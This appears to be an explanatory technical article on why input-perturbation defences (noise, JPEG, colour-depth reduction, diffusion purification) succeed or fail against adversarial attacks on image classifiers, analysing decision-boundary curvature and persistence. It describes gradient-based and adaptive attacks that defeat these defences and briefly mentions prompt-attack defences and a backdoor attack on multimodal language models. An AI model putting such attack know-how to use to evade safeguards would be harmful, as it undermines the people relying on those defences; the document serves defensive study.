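# Why input-perturbation defences succeed or fail against adversarial attacks

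## Perturbation defences and how their success is measured

An input-perturbation defence alters every input to a machine-learning model before the model processes it, in order to undo changes that an attacker may have made. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers first built input-perturbation defences for image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list, and later for language-model prompts. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts defences into adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data; detection, which tries to tell them from ordinary inputs; and input transformation, the class discussed here. Most input transformations leave the model unchanged, so an operator can put one in front of a classifier that somebody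 else trained.

### One attacked image

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) started with a photograph that VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, correctly labels as a goldfinch. They altered it with the Basic Iterative Method, an attack that repeatedly shifts every pixel by a small step in whichever direction favours a chosen wrong label. VGG-16 then labelled the altered picture "indigo bunting", another bird. Next, they added Gaussian noise to both pictures, changing each pixel value by a random amount drawn independently from a bell curve, whose standard deviation σ sets the typical size of the change. At each of a series of noise levels between 0 and 2, they classified 100 noisy copies and counted the labels.

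The original photograph kept its label over a wide range of noise levels. On the attacked copy, the count for "indigo bunting" fell sharply at a much lower noise level, and the true label, "goldfinch", became the most common again. A system that added noise of about that strength to every incoming picture would therefore have classified this one correctly more often than not, without having to detect the attack. However, this worked only over a short range of noise levels. With somewhat more noise, unrelated classes replaced the true label, and for some other images the true label was never the most common at any noise level.

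### Distances, boundaries and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, one for each colour of each pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so it is a point in a 150,528-dimensional space. The classifier is a function f from points to labels, and an adversarial example x_adv lies close to a correctly classified x but has f(x_adv) ≠ f(x).

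"Close" needs a measure. The size of a change to an input is its distortion, and two measures dominate the literature:

- L2 distortion, ‖x − x_adv‖₂, is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change: square the difference at every position, add up, take the root.
- L∞ distortion is the largest difference at any single position.

L∞ and L2 measures of the same distortion can differ greatly. Shifting all 150,528 values in an image by 4/255, a barely visible change, gives an L∞ distortion of about 0.016 and an L2 distortion of about 6.1. Switching one value from 0 to 1 gives a distortion of 1 on both measures.

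The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. Bell and colleagues define it as the set of points that are not in the interior of any class, where a point is in the interior if every sufficiently small ball around it receives a single label. A successful attack moves the image across the boundary. The distance it lands past the boundary, called its depth, varies between attacks.

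Attackers who have the model's weights usually use the gradient of the loss to move an image across the decision boundary. The loss is high when the model gives the true label a low probability, and its gradient shows how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. Three gradient-based attacks are common in this literature. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps that raise the loss, and after each step it pulls the image back to within a fixed distance of the original. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) minimises the distortion plus a constant c times a penalty for failing to change the label, so a larger c makes misclassification more reliable but the distortion larger. DeepFool treats the boundary near the image as flat, steps to the nearest point on it, and repeats until the label changes. PGD and C&W can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts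 as a success, or aimed at one chosen label, as in the attack on the goldfinch. DeepFool is untargeted because it moves towards whichever class is nearest.

### The defence as a noisy channel

*An Empirical Evaluation of Perturbation-based Defenses* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) provides a common notation for all these defences. It treats each one as a noisy channel, an idea from signal processing. The channel turns the input x into a degraded version x′, which the model then classifies.

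x′ ~ C(x),  y = f(x′)

The tilde means "drawn from". C(x) is a distribution of possible outputs if the defence is random, and a single output if it is deterministic, as with compression. The channel's distortion, δ_c = E‖C(x) − x‖₂, is the average distance by which the defence moves an input. The attack's distortion is δ_adv = ‖x − x_adv‖₂. Much of the argument about these defences concerns how the two distortions are related.

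Their study is the fullest side-by-side test of the simple channels. It covers ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes), ResNet-20 on SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers), and ResNet-50 on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). The ResNets are convolutional networks, and the number in each name gives the network's depth. Without attack or defence, ResNet-18 correctly classifies 93.56% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.13% of those from ImageNet.

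The simplest channel adds noise to the input, x′ = x + ε, where ε may be Gaussian, uniform between −B and B, or Laplace, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian.

Colour-depth reduction (many papers call it feature squeezing) rounds each pixel value v to one of the levels that b bits can express:

C(v, b) = round((2^b − 1) · v) / (2^b − 1)

Rounding removes most small perturbations but magnifies a few. With b = 2, the levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If an attacker moves a pixel from 0.40 to 0.43, both values round to 1/3 and the change disappears. But if the attacker moves it from 0.49 to 0.51, the rounded value goes from 1/3 to 2/3, so a change of 0.02 becomes one of 0.33.

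JPEG compression also rounds values, but it rounds the frequency components of small blocks of the image, and does so more coarsely as the quality setting q decreases. Dziedzic and Krishnan use a simpler frequency-based method, which computes the Fourier transform of the image, sets every component above a cut-off frequency to zero and transforms back. They also test a compression that keeps only the dominant terms of the image's singular value decomposition. Some compressors are trained networks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ComDefend, in which one network reduces the image to its main structure and another rebuilds it at high quality.

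Other defences move or resize the image instead of altering its pixel values. Random resizing and padding scales the image to a random size and fills the margin with zeros. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad et al., 2020) describes a crop-and-rescale defence that takes 30 random crops, enlarges each and averages the model's predictions over them. The hope is that a perturbation will lose its effect once it is moved from its exact position. This defence also changes the model, since its designers train the classifier on cropped images.

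Purification, the most elaborate family of perturbation defences, passes the input through a generative model trained to produce ordinary images, and a classifier then labels the regenerated image. DiffPure, the best-known example, adds noise to the image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images.

These methods cannot be applied directly to text, because a prompt is a string of discrete symbols. Text defences instead replace, insert or swap characters at random, or have a second language model paraphrase the prompt before the defended model processes it.

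### Two conditions and two accuracies

For an input that the model gets right on its own, every one of these channels has to satisfy two conditions:

f(C(x)) = f(x)  and  f(C(x_adv)) = f(x)

A perturbation defence must preserve the correct label on clean inputs and restore it on attacked ones. These goals conflict, because a stronger perturbation obscures more of the attack but also more of the image. Sharad and colleagues tuned their defence's noise level with this trade-off in mind, and found on ten-class data that too much noise drives accuracy on clean images towards 10%, the level of random guessing. The recovery window is the range of defence distortions large enough to undo the attack but small enough to keep the true label, and it is not guaranteed to exist. In the goldfinch example, it was the short range of σ in which "goldfinch" had the highest count.

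Clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs that the model classifies correctly with the defence switched on, measures the first condition. It falls as the perturbation gets stronger. In Dziedzic and Krishnan's tests on CIFAR-10, uniform noise with a bound of 0.03 lowered it by about one percentage point, and a bound of 0.1 lowered it by 23. Operators incur this loss on all their traffic, even when nobody is attacking.

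Robust accuracy measures the second condition. It is the share of attacked inputs that the model classifies correctly with the defence on. If the defence is random, the same adversarial example may fail on one run and succeed on the next, so a single run gives little information; Sharad and colleagues averaged over 200 runs. They call a defence effective if it sharply lowers the attacker's success rate at a given distortion, or if the attacker needs a much larger distortion to keep the old success rate. This definition allows for partial success, such as doubling the necessary distortion, even if every attack eventually gets through.

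Robust accuracy should not exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unaltered if the defended model already misclassifies it. Published tables sometimes break this rule. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) reports that a ResNet-v2 classifier behind JPEG compression at q = 50 has a clean accuracy of 44.97% but a robust accuracy of 62.43% against an L2 version of PGD. These figures are hard to reconcile unless they were measured on different sets of images or one of them is wrong. Some researchers count only attacks that fooled the undefended model, while others count all inputs, so their percentages are not comparable.

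When the attacker wants something other than a wrong label, such as a forbidden answer from a language model, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the desired output.

### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack, and attacks differ most in what their makers knew about the defence. Dziedzic and Krishnan distinguish three settings for an attacker with full access to the model, which differ only in this knowledge. In the non-adaptive setting, the attacker assumes there is no defence. In the partially adaptive setting, the attacker knows that some perturbation will be applied to the input before it reaches the model, but not which one. In the adaptive setting, the attacker knows the exact defence and can run it while searching for an adversarial example.

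Sharad and colleagues classify attackers as blackbox, graybox or whitebox. Their non-adaptive attacker is blackbox and has only public information, while an attacker who has the network's weights but doesn't know about the defence is graybox. Dziedzic and Krishnan call the second attacker white-box and non-adaptive. Their scheme is better for studying defences because only one thing changes between settings. In Sharad and colleagues' scheme, moving from blackbox to whitebox gives the attacker both the model and the defence, so either could explain a fall in accuracy.

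A defence's measured success depends greatly on whether the attack takes the defence into account. Guesmi and Shafique tested several defences on ImageNet pictures against PGD with an L∞ limit of 4/255, first non-adaptively and then with adaptive attacks. In the table, BaRT is a random mixture of blurs, noise and colour shifts, and ViT-B/16 is an image classifier that uses the transformer architecture, as language models do.

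| Model | Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, non-adaptive PGD | Robust accuracy, adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | JPEG, q = 50 | 74.07% | 35.45% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 | BaRT | 68.78% | 31.22% | 7.31% |
| ResNet-v2 | JPEG, q = 50 | 44.97% | 41.27% | 0% |
| ResNet-v2 | BaRT | 50.79% | 23.28% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-v2 | DiffPure | 67.79% | 65.43% | 36.43% |

The JPEG step is the same in both columns, but the adaptive attacker optimised for an image that is still misclassified after compression, and on these models always found one. DiffPure resisted better, but a full gradient through its diffusion model needed more memory than Guesmi and Shafique had, so a better-equipped attacker might do more damage than their 36.43% implies. The percentages for ViT-B/16 with JPEG are all multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test set of only about 189 images. With so few images, sampling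 error could explain gaps of a few points between defences, but not a fall from 35% to zero.

Newer work on other targets shows the same pattern. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked a small classifier on a local device that passes an image to a larger model in the cloud when its confidence is low. The attacker's aim was to force this costly hand-over, not to change the label. They tested twelve settings of JPEG, colour-depth reduction, noise, median filtering and resizing. Against a non-adaptive attack, the best setting still let 85.6% of attacked images go to the cloud, and adaptive attacks pushed the figure back to at least 99.8% for every setting. The defences also reduced the device's accuracy on clean images by up to 6.1 points. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that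 take both images and text, although there the attacker had also planted a hidden weakness in the model beforehand, which makes defence harder.

A robust accuracy figure is close to meaningless unless it is reported with the attacker's level of knowledge. A good score against a non-adaptive attack still needs explaining, because random noise often restores the correct label even though it contains no information about the attack.

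### The candidate explanations

The literature offers five, and they can be true together.

- The shape of the decision boundary: around an adversarial example the wrong class may occupy a thin or sharply curved region, so that most random steps lead out of it.
- Depth past the boundary: an attack that minimises distortion stops just across the line, where a small push is enough to bring the image back, while a stronger attack goes deeper and may close the recovery window.
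- The size and kind of the perturbation: success may depend on how far the defence moves the input, or on whether it removes the particular sort of detail, such as fine high-frequency texture, in which the attack resides.
- The attacker's knowledge: the defence may succeed only because nobody optimised the attack against it.
- The attacker's search: noise may corrupt the gradients or the query results that guide the attack, so that the search fails although adversarial examples are still there to find.

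The explanations predict different results when the attacker improves. If depth determines whether an attack succeeds, a non-adaptive attacker can succeed just by accepting more distortion, without knowing anything about the defence. If the defence only obstructs the attacker's search, extra distortion should not matter, and a better estimate of the gradient should be enough to break the defence.

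## Random noise near flat and curved decision boundaries

A flat decision boundary can explain why moderate noise did not change the label of the original goldfinch photograph, but not why the same noise made the true label the most common again on the attacked copy. A slightly curved boundary can explain the second result.

### Why noise rarely harms a true image

Take an image x at distance a from a flat boundary in D dimensions, and add Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to each of its D pixel values. The squared length of ε is a sum of D terms that average σ² each, so its length is close to σ√D, with little variation between draws when D is large. However, only movement perpendicular to the boundary can take the image across. If n is the unit vector pointing from x straight at the boundary, the noise moves the image along n by n·ε. This is a Gaussian number with mean zero and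 standard deviation σ, however large D is. So

P(noise changes the label) = Φ(−a/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so D = 3072 and √D is about 55. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 has a length of about 2.8. Yet a clean image only 0.2 from a flat boundary is misclassified in about 3 draws out of 100,000, because the noise would have to move it four standard deviations in one particular direction. An attacker who knows that direction can reliably change the label with a distortion of about 0.2.

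Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the formula round to predict how close the nearest error lies:

a = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

If a linear model gets a share μ = 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, it must have an error 0.23 away from the original input. In three dimensions, the noise would be about 0.17 long, so an error at that distance would be unsurprising. In 3072 dimensions, the noise is 5.54 long, more than 20 times the distance to the error.

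They then tested the prediction on real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell close to the flat-boundary prediction. The largest departure was for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose errors were farther away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. If the boundary with that class were flat, it would be 0.246 away, and a targeted attack found an image classified as a miniature poodle at 0.189. But an untargeted attack on the same picture found another class, indri, at only 0.024, so the prediction can be good for one class even when another class is much nearer.

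A flat boundary is also the best case for a noisy image because, by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no other boundary with the same error rate puts the median noisy copy farther from an error. If a model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.05, at least half of all copies lie within 0.12 of an error, whatever the boundary's shape. Noise that leaves the true label in place has therefore not moved the image to a safer position.

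### Theorems on noise, dimension and curvature

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a result that covers everything between pure noise and an unrestricted attack. They considered an attacker who can move the image only along combinations of m random directions. Let r be the length of the smallest change that alters the label when every direction is open, and r_m the length of the smallest one within the restricted set. For a flat boundary,

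r_m ≈ √(D/m) · r

The square root arises because m random directions capture, on average, a share m/D of the squared length of n. With m = 1, the attacker can move the image only along one random line and must move it about √D times as far as an unrestricted attacker would. With m = D/100, the factor is 10, so an attacker with very little freedom is still dangerous.

The approximation is tight when m is a few hundred or more. For a single random line, it gives only a rough scale, because at the confidence setting plotted in the paper, the theorem's constants allow any value from about 0.3 to 33 times √D · r.

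Curved boundaries obey the same law if the curvature is low enough. Fawzi and colleagues define curvature by fitting balls. At each point of the boundary they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, on whichever side has less room, and the curvature κ is one divided by the smallest such radius anywhere. The law holds, with slightly wider constants, when

κ · r ≤ 0.2 · m / (ζD)

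where ζ is a constant of at least 1. The condition applies to the boundary between each pair of classes separately, because corners where several classes meet can have unlimited curvature.

"Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise" tests the law r_m ≈ √(D/m) · r, where r is the distance from an image to the decision boundary and r_m is the distance when the perturbation is confined to a random m-dimensional subspace of the D-dimensional input space. The paper computes both distances for 1,000 images on each of four classifiers, the largest being VGG-19 on ImageNet. The average ratio of measured to predicted r_m stays between 1.00 and 1.10 for every m tested from D/4 down to D/100. The agreement is impressive, but D/100 is still about 31 directions on CIFAR-10, so these figures do not test noise along a single random line. The paper also judges the boundary's curvature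 from two-dimensional slices, because the full curvature is hard to estimate.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, studied how often random noise would reveal that an image is open to attack. Their first theorem takes noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R around an image at distance a from a flat boundary:

P(noise changes the label) ≤ ½ (1 − a²/R²)^(D/2)

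This bound shrinks exponentially as D grows if R is fixed, but not if the noise per pixel is fixed. In that case R grows like σ√D, and the bound approaches ½ exp(−a²/2σ²), which doesn't depend on D. For the CIFAR-10 image above, the bound is 0.016%, while the exact figure is 0.003%. The ratio a/σ therefore determines how well a true image is protected from noise of a given strength per pixel, and the dimension determines how far the length of that harmless noise can exceed a.

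Their later theorems add a distribution of images. Two classes come from two balls of radius 1 whose centres lie 2h apart, with a flat boundary midway. In high dimensions nearly every image then lies about h from the boundary. The classifier is almost always right, an attack slightly longer than h succeeds on almost every image, and the gradient of the loss points in the best direction. A perturbation that carries one image well past the boundary also carries most others of its class across. Random noise from a ball of radius R, meanwhile, changes a label with probability at most

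A (1 − (h/(1 + R))²)^(D/2)

where A is 1 if images are spread evenly through their balls and larger if they cluster. With h = 0.05, R = 2.5 and A = 1, the bound is less than one in a million for a 224 by 224 colour image. At the size of a CIFAR-10 image it is 73%, which hardly rules anything out; the true rate in this model is about 15%.

A further theorem covers a curved boundary whose slope never exceeds L. Between an image and its noisy copy, the boundary can rise by up to L times the length of the noise, so the theorem is informative only for images farther from the boundary than that. For an image 0.2 away and noise of length 2.8, L must be below about 0.07 for the theorem to be informative.

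Sutton and colleagues also trained small networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For each image, they found the smallest step along the gradient that caused a misclassification, then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that step's length. In the median class pair, such a step existed for about 90% of correctly classified test images. With noise up to five times as long as the step, only 2.57% of those images changed label in any of the 2,000 draws. With noise up to ten times as long, 40.57% did.

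Random noise is far less harmful than an attack of the same length, but the result for noise ten times as long does not fit a flat boundary. If the boundary were flat and lay where the attack crossed it, about one draw in 66 million would change the label, and 2,000 draws per image would change the label of about 0.003% of images. Either the boundary bends towards some of the images, or it lies closer than the attack found. The attack searched only one direction per image, so it could have missed a closer boundary, and one at about three-fifths of the reported distance would account for the result.

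### Why a flat boundary cannot explain recovery

Now put the attacked image x_adv at depth d past a flat boundary. It returns to the true class only if the noise moves it back by more than d, so

P(the wrong label survives) = Φ(d/σ)

Since d is positive, this probability is always more than one half. For every noise vector that moves the image back across the boundary, the opposite vector is equally likely and moves it farther into the wrong class. With d = 0.02 and σ = 0.05, the wrong label survives 66% of the time. Stronger noise lowers the figure towards 50% but never below it. The true label became the most common among the goldfinch's noisy copies, which could not happen with two classes and one flat boundary.

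The result of Fawzi and colleagues does not remove this limit. They measure how far noise must go along a random line to reach the boundary, taking the shorter of the two directions, but the noise is equally likely to go in either direction.

Sutton and colleagues concluded that random noise is very unlikely to restore the right answer on an attacked image. Their theorems do not establish this for shallow attacks. The theorems they rely on cover images with a fixed gap to the decision boundary, but an attack that minimises distortion leaves almost no gap. At a depth of 0.02, their first theorem gives an upper limit on recovery of 46%, and the exact figure is 34%.

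Another of their models is closer to a shallow attack. In it, two half-balls of images meet along their flat faces with no gap. They proved that the chance of a label change stays above zero however large D becomes. If the noise comes from a ball of the same radius as the half-balls, the chance tends to one quarter.

### A boundary that bends around the wrong class

Suppose instead that the wrong class occupies a ball of radius 20. Its surface curves gently compared with the size of the cube of possible images, which has a diagonal of 55. An attacked image at depth 0.02 is 19.98 from the centre. Random noise of length 2.77 is almost perpendicular to the line from the centre to the image, because nearly all directions in a high-dimensional space are. By Pythagoras, the noisy copy is about √(19.98² + 2.77²) = 20.17 from the centre, which puts it outside the ball, even though the noise was generated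 without using the boundary's location.

The general calculation needs a local definition of curvature. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) start from the difference F between the scores of two classes, which is zero on the boundary between them. Along a unit direction v within the boundary's tangent plane, the curvature is

κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

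where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F and ∇F its gradient. If F is the true class's score minus the wrong class's, positive κ means that a sideways step along v leads into the true class. The principal curvatures κ₁, …, κ_(D−1) are the values along the perpendicular directions in which the surface bends most and least. A ball of radius 20 has 1/20 = 0.05 in every direction.

Near the boundary point closest to x_adv, a quadratic surface approximates the boundary. At sideways offsets u₁, …, u_(D−1), it has moved into the wrong class's side by

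½ (κ₁u₁² + … + κ_(D−1)u_(D−1)²)

Noise makes each offset a Gaussian number whose square averages σ². So on average the boundary has moved past the noisy copy by

Δ = ½ σ² (κ₁ + … + κ_(D−1))

When the curvature is spread over many directions, the sum varies little between draws, and the noisy input keeps the wrong label with probability about Φ((d − Δ)/σ). In the CIFAR-10 example, with a curvature of 0.05 in every direction, Δ is ½ × 0.0025 × 0.05 × 3071, or about 0.19. That is nearly ten times the depth of the attack, so the input keeps the wrong label about 0.03% of the time.

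Weak noise does much less, because Δ grows with the square of σ, while the random movement towards or away from the boundary grows only with σ itself. For the same attack at depth 0.02:

| Noise level σ | Length of the noise | Wrong label survives, flat boundary | Wrong label survives, curvature 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 98% | 89% |
| 0.02 | 1.1 | 84% | 30% |
| 0.03 | 1.7 | 75% | 5% |
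| 0.05 | 2.8 | 66% | 0.03% |
| 0.10 | 5.5 | 58% | below 0.01% |

The recovery window therefore has a lower edge in this model. Half the noisy copies recover when Δ equals d, which happens here at σ ≈ 0.016. Deeper attacks in the same model need stronger noise.

The 2016 theorem does not cover this much curvature. For an image 0.02 from the boundary, its condition on κ allows at most about 0.003 for a single random line, 15 times less than 0.05. Noise starts to matter at a flat boundary when σ is about equal to the image's distance r, and the limit is this low because the condition keeps Δ below a tenth of r at that noise level. This keeps the flat-boundary law accurate by excluding the effect that would make recovery reliable.

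The sign of the curvature matters as much as its size. When the boundary bends around the wrong class, the same shift of 0.19 adds to the distance between the boundary and a true image on the other side, so noise is even less likely to change the label of a true image 0.2 away. If the boundary bends around the true class by the same amount, both results reverse. The attacked image almost always keeps its wrong label, and the true image loses its label 44% of the time.

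Uniform noise with a bound of 0.1 lowered the clean accuracy of Dziedzic and Krishnan's CIFAR-10 classifier by 23 points. This noise has a standard deviation of about 0.058 per pixel value, so it would push an image across a flat boundary 0.2 away only about 0.03% of the time. Many images must therefore have boundaries much closer than 0.2, or boundaries that bend around them.

### Curvature in only a few directions

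Assuming equal curvature in all 3,071 directions is convenient but probably wrong. Fawzi and colleagues measured almost no curvature in the large majority of directions, and Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point they examined (*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, 2026). Since Δ depends on the sum of the curvatures, those of opposite sign cancel.

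If only 50 directions have a curvature of 0.05 and the rest are flat, Δ falls to 0.003 and 63% of noisy copies keep the wrong label, barely less than at a flat boundary. To bring Δ back to 0.19, each of the 50 directions would need a curvature of about 3.1, or a radius of a third of a unit. About 0.2% of noisy copies would then keep the wrong label. Concentrating the same total curvature in five directions raises the figure to about 5%. The average shift is unchanged, but the shift for each copy now depends on only five random numbers, which are sometimes all small.

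Geometry also limits how much curvature can be concentrated in a few directions. If an image's nearest boundary point is at distance d, the boundary there cannot curve around the image more tightly than a sphere of radius d, so no principal curvature can exceed 1/d. At a distance of 0.02 this limit is 50, so the total curvature of 154 required in the example must be spread over at least four directions.

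A defender who knew the curved directions could confine the noise to them. Noise with σ = 0.05 in 50 directions has a length of only about 0.35, yet it produces the same shift as noise with the same σ in every direction if all the curvature lies in those 50. But these directions also matter for clean images. Fawzi and colleagues found 200 highly curved directions that many images share, and the classifier was much less robust to noise within them than to noise outside them.

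### Limits of the quadratic model

The quadratic surface fits the boundary near one point, but noise of length 2.8 is about 140 times as long as the attack's depth of 0.02. The survival rate depends on where the boundary runs at that distance, which its curvature at the nearest point may not predict well. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) instead assumes only that the boundary stays between two parallel planes within a given radius of the image. The analysis still holds if the boundary has small ripples, but the radius must be large enough to contain the noise.

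Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into pieces and is linear on each. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that the curvature of its decision boundary is zero or undefined everywhere. The boundary bends only where its flat faces meet, which second derivatives do not capture, so any measured curvature is an average over some distance.

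Noise can still recover the correct label when the boundary consists of flat faces, if there are enough of them. Suppose ten mutually perpendicular faces each lie 0.02 from the attacked image. The wrong label survives only if the noise crosses none of them, which at σ = 0.05 happens with probability 0.655 to the tenth power, or about 1.5%. Recovery requires the wrong-class region to narrow around the image, whether through smooth curvature or many corners.

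The model also leaves out the limits on pixel values. Clipping noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1 makes the noise smaller, and on average it leaves very dark pixels brighter and very bright pixels darker than they were before the noise was added.

Finally, the model has only two classes, so an image that leaves the wrong class always returns to the true one. A real classifier has other classes nearby, and stronger noise can push the image into one of them, as it did with the goldfinch. The recovery window therefore has an upper limit, which is absent from a model whose only boundary curves around the wrong class.

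## Measurements of stability around adversarial examples

To test whether the decision boundaries of trained networks bend around the wrong class, researchers have counted the labels the networks assign to noisy copies of an input, computed derivatives of the networks' outputs, and tracked how the label changes as the input moves in chosen directions.

### Sampling the region around an input

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, picked one image of the digit 0 at random from MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They attacked it with three versions of C&W, which minimise the L2 distortion, the L∞ distortion and the number of altered pixels. Each version produced one adversarial example for each of the nine wrong digits, 27 in all. Around each of these, and around the original, they drew 10,000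 points uniformly from the cube

B(x, r) = {y : 0 ≤ y_j ≤ 1 and |y_j − x_j| ≤ r for every pixel j}

with r = 0.3, and classified every point. The network labelled almost all the points around the original image 0. Around most of the adversarial examples, it also gave a majority of the points the label 0, although it gave the adversarial example itself another label.

Cao and Gong concluded that adversarial examples lie close to the boundary, but closeness alone would not produce this result if the noise were symmetric. With a flat boundary, most samples would still get the wrong label, however close the example was to it. Noise from this cube is asymmetric because most MNIST pixels are black (value 0) and the cube stops at 0, so sampling can only brighten them, by 0.15 on average. If three-quarters of the pixels are black (588 of 784), the centre of the sampled points lies about 3.6 from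 the image (0.15 × √588). Some of the recovery may come from this consistent brightening rather than from curvature of the boundary.

One digit is also a very small sample, but the effect is wider than that. When Cao and Gong classified each input by the most common label in its cube, targeted C&W attacks that had always succeeded on the plain network succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. (A targeted attack also fails if the input ends up with some third label, so these figures do not give the share of true labels recovered.)

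### Persistence

A cube of fixed size tests one noise level. Bell and colleagues instead measured how strong the noise must be before the label becomes unreliable. They call an input x (γ, σ)-stable if

P(f(x + ε) = f(x)) ≥ γ

for Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ. The γ-persistence of x is the largest σ* such that x is (γ, σ)-stable at every noise level below σ*. They mostly set γ to 0.7 and found σ* by bisection, raising σ when more than 70% of the noisy copies kept the label and lowering it when fewer did. Small changes to γ made little difference to their results.

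For an input at distance a from a flat boundary, the share of noisy copies that keep its label is Φ(a/σ), which equals 0.7 when σ = a/0.524. The input's 0.7-persistence is therefore about 1.9 times its distance from the boundary, whichever side it is on.

For ImageNet, Bell and colleagues attacked each of a set of goldfinch photographs towards 28 randomly chosen wrong classes. They ran six attacks on VGG-16 and on AlexNet, an older and shallower network, and kept the attacks that succeeded. On VGG-16, the average 0.7-persistence was 0.0146 for the original photographs and 0.0011 for the adversarial examples, a 13-fold difference. On AlexNet, the averages were 0.0155 and 0.0049, about a threefold difference. These averages are far below the noise levels of 0 to 2 in the experiment on a single goldfinch. This suggests that the two experiments use different scales, so the ratios are safer to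 interpret than the absolute values.

However, low persistence does not guarantee that noise will recover the true label. Bell and colleagues found that the most common label among the noisy copies was often some other "background" class, different from both the true class and the attacker's.

### Networks on which the order reverses

Bell and colleagues repeated and extended an MNIST experiment that Szegedy and colleagues published in 2014. They trained networks of increasing complexity, attacked each one with L-BFGS (a general-purpose optimisation method), and averaged the persistence of 300 natural and 300 adversarial images per network. In the table, distortions are ordinary L2 lengths, and regularisation is a training penalty that keeps weights small.

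| Network | Test accuracy | Average attack distortion | Persistence, natural | Persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, weak regularisation | 92.09% | 3.4 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| One layer, medium regularisation | 90.77% | 5.0 | 1.37 | 4.25 |
| One layer, strong regularisation | 86.89% | 7.8 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 97.31% | 2.4 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 97.36% | 3.4 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
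| Convolutional, 32 channels | 98.96% | 3.1 | 0.78 | 0.084 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.22% | 2.8 | 0.79 | 0.093 |

On the one-layer networks, the adversarial examples were more stable than the natural images. Noise could not defend these networks, because any noise strong enough to change the wrong labels of adversarial examples would also change the correct labels of natural images.

The reversal also shows that an input can be adversarial without being unstable. A one-layer network's class scores are almost directly weighted sums of the pixels, so its boundaries are essentially flat and persistence measures distance to them. If only two classes mattered, a persistence of 12.22 would put the average adversarial example about 6.4 past the boundary, which is most of the attack's distortion of 7.8. By the same calculation, the average natural image is only about 1.0 from the boundary,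 so the attacked images lie much deeper in the wrong class than natural images do in their own.

Bell and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that an attack on a simple network has to distort the image so much that the result is often more stable than a natural image. This fits the trend among the three one-layer networks, but it can't be the whole explanation. Attacks on the weakly regularised one-layer network and the convolutional network with 4 channels needed almost the same distortion, 3.4, yet the persistence of the adversarial examples was 1.68 and 0.027 respectively. Attacks on the convolutional networks in the table also needed larger distortions than attacks on the network with two hidden layers, but produced adversarial examples that were at least six times less persistent. Either the convolutional networks' boundaries have a different shape, or the attack stopped at a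 shallower depth on them. Bell and colleagues favour the first possibility and suggest that networks with more parameters tend to have more curved boundaries.

### Evidence that the boundary is curved

Low average persistence does not show that the boundary is curved, since an adversarial example just past a flat boundary would also have low persistence. A better test compares points at equal distances on either side of the boundary. Bell and colleagues measured persistence along a straight line from a goldfinch photograph to its adversarial copy. At a flat boundary, persistence would fall towards zero as the path approached the crossing and then rise again at the same rate. They found a sharp drop around the boundary, and concluded that the boundary there curves in favour of the goldfinch class.

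The curved boundary in the earlier CIFAR-10 example would produce this effect. With a curvature of 0.05 in every direction, a point 0.02 inside the true class keeps its label in over 99% of draws at any noise level, while a point 0.02 inside the wrong class has a 0.7-persistence of 0.013. If the boundary were flat, both points would have a 0.7-persistence of 0.038.

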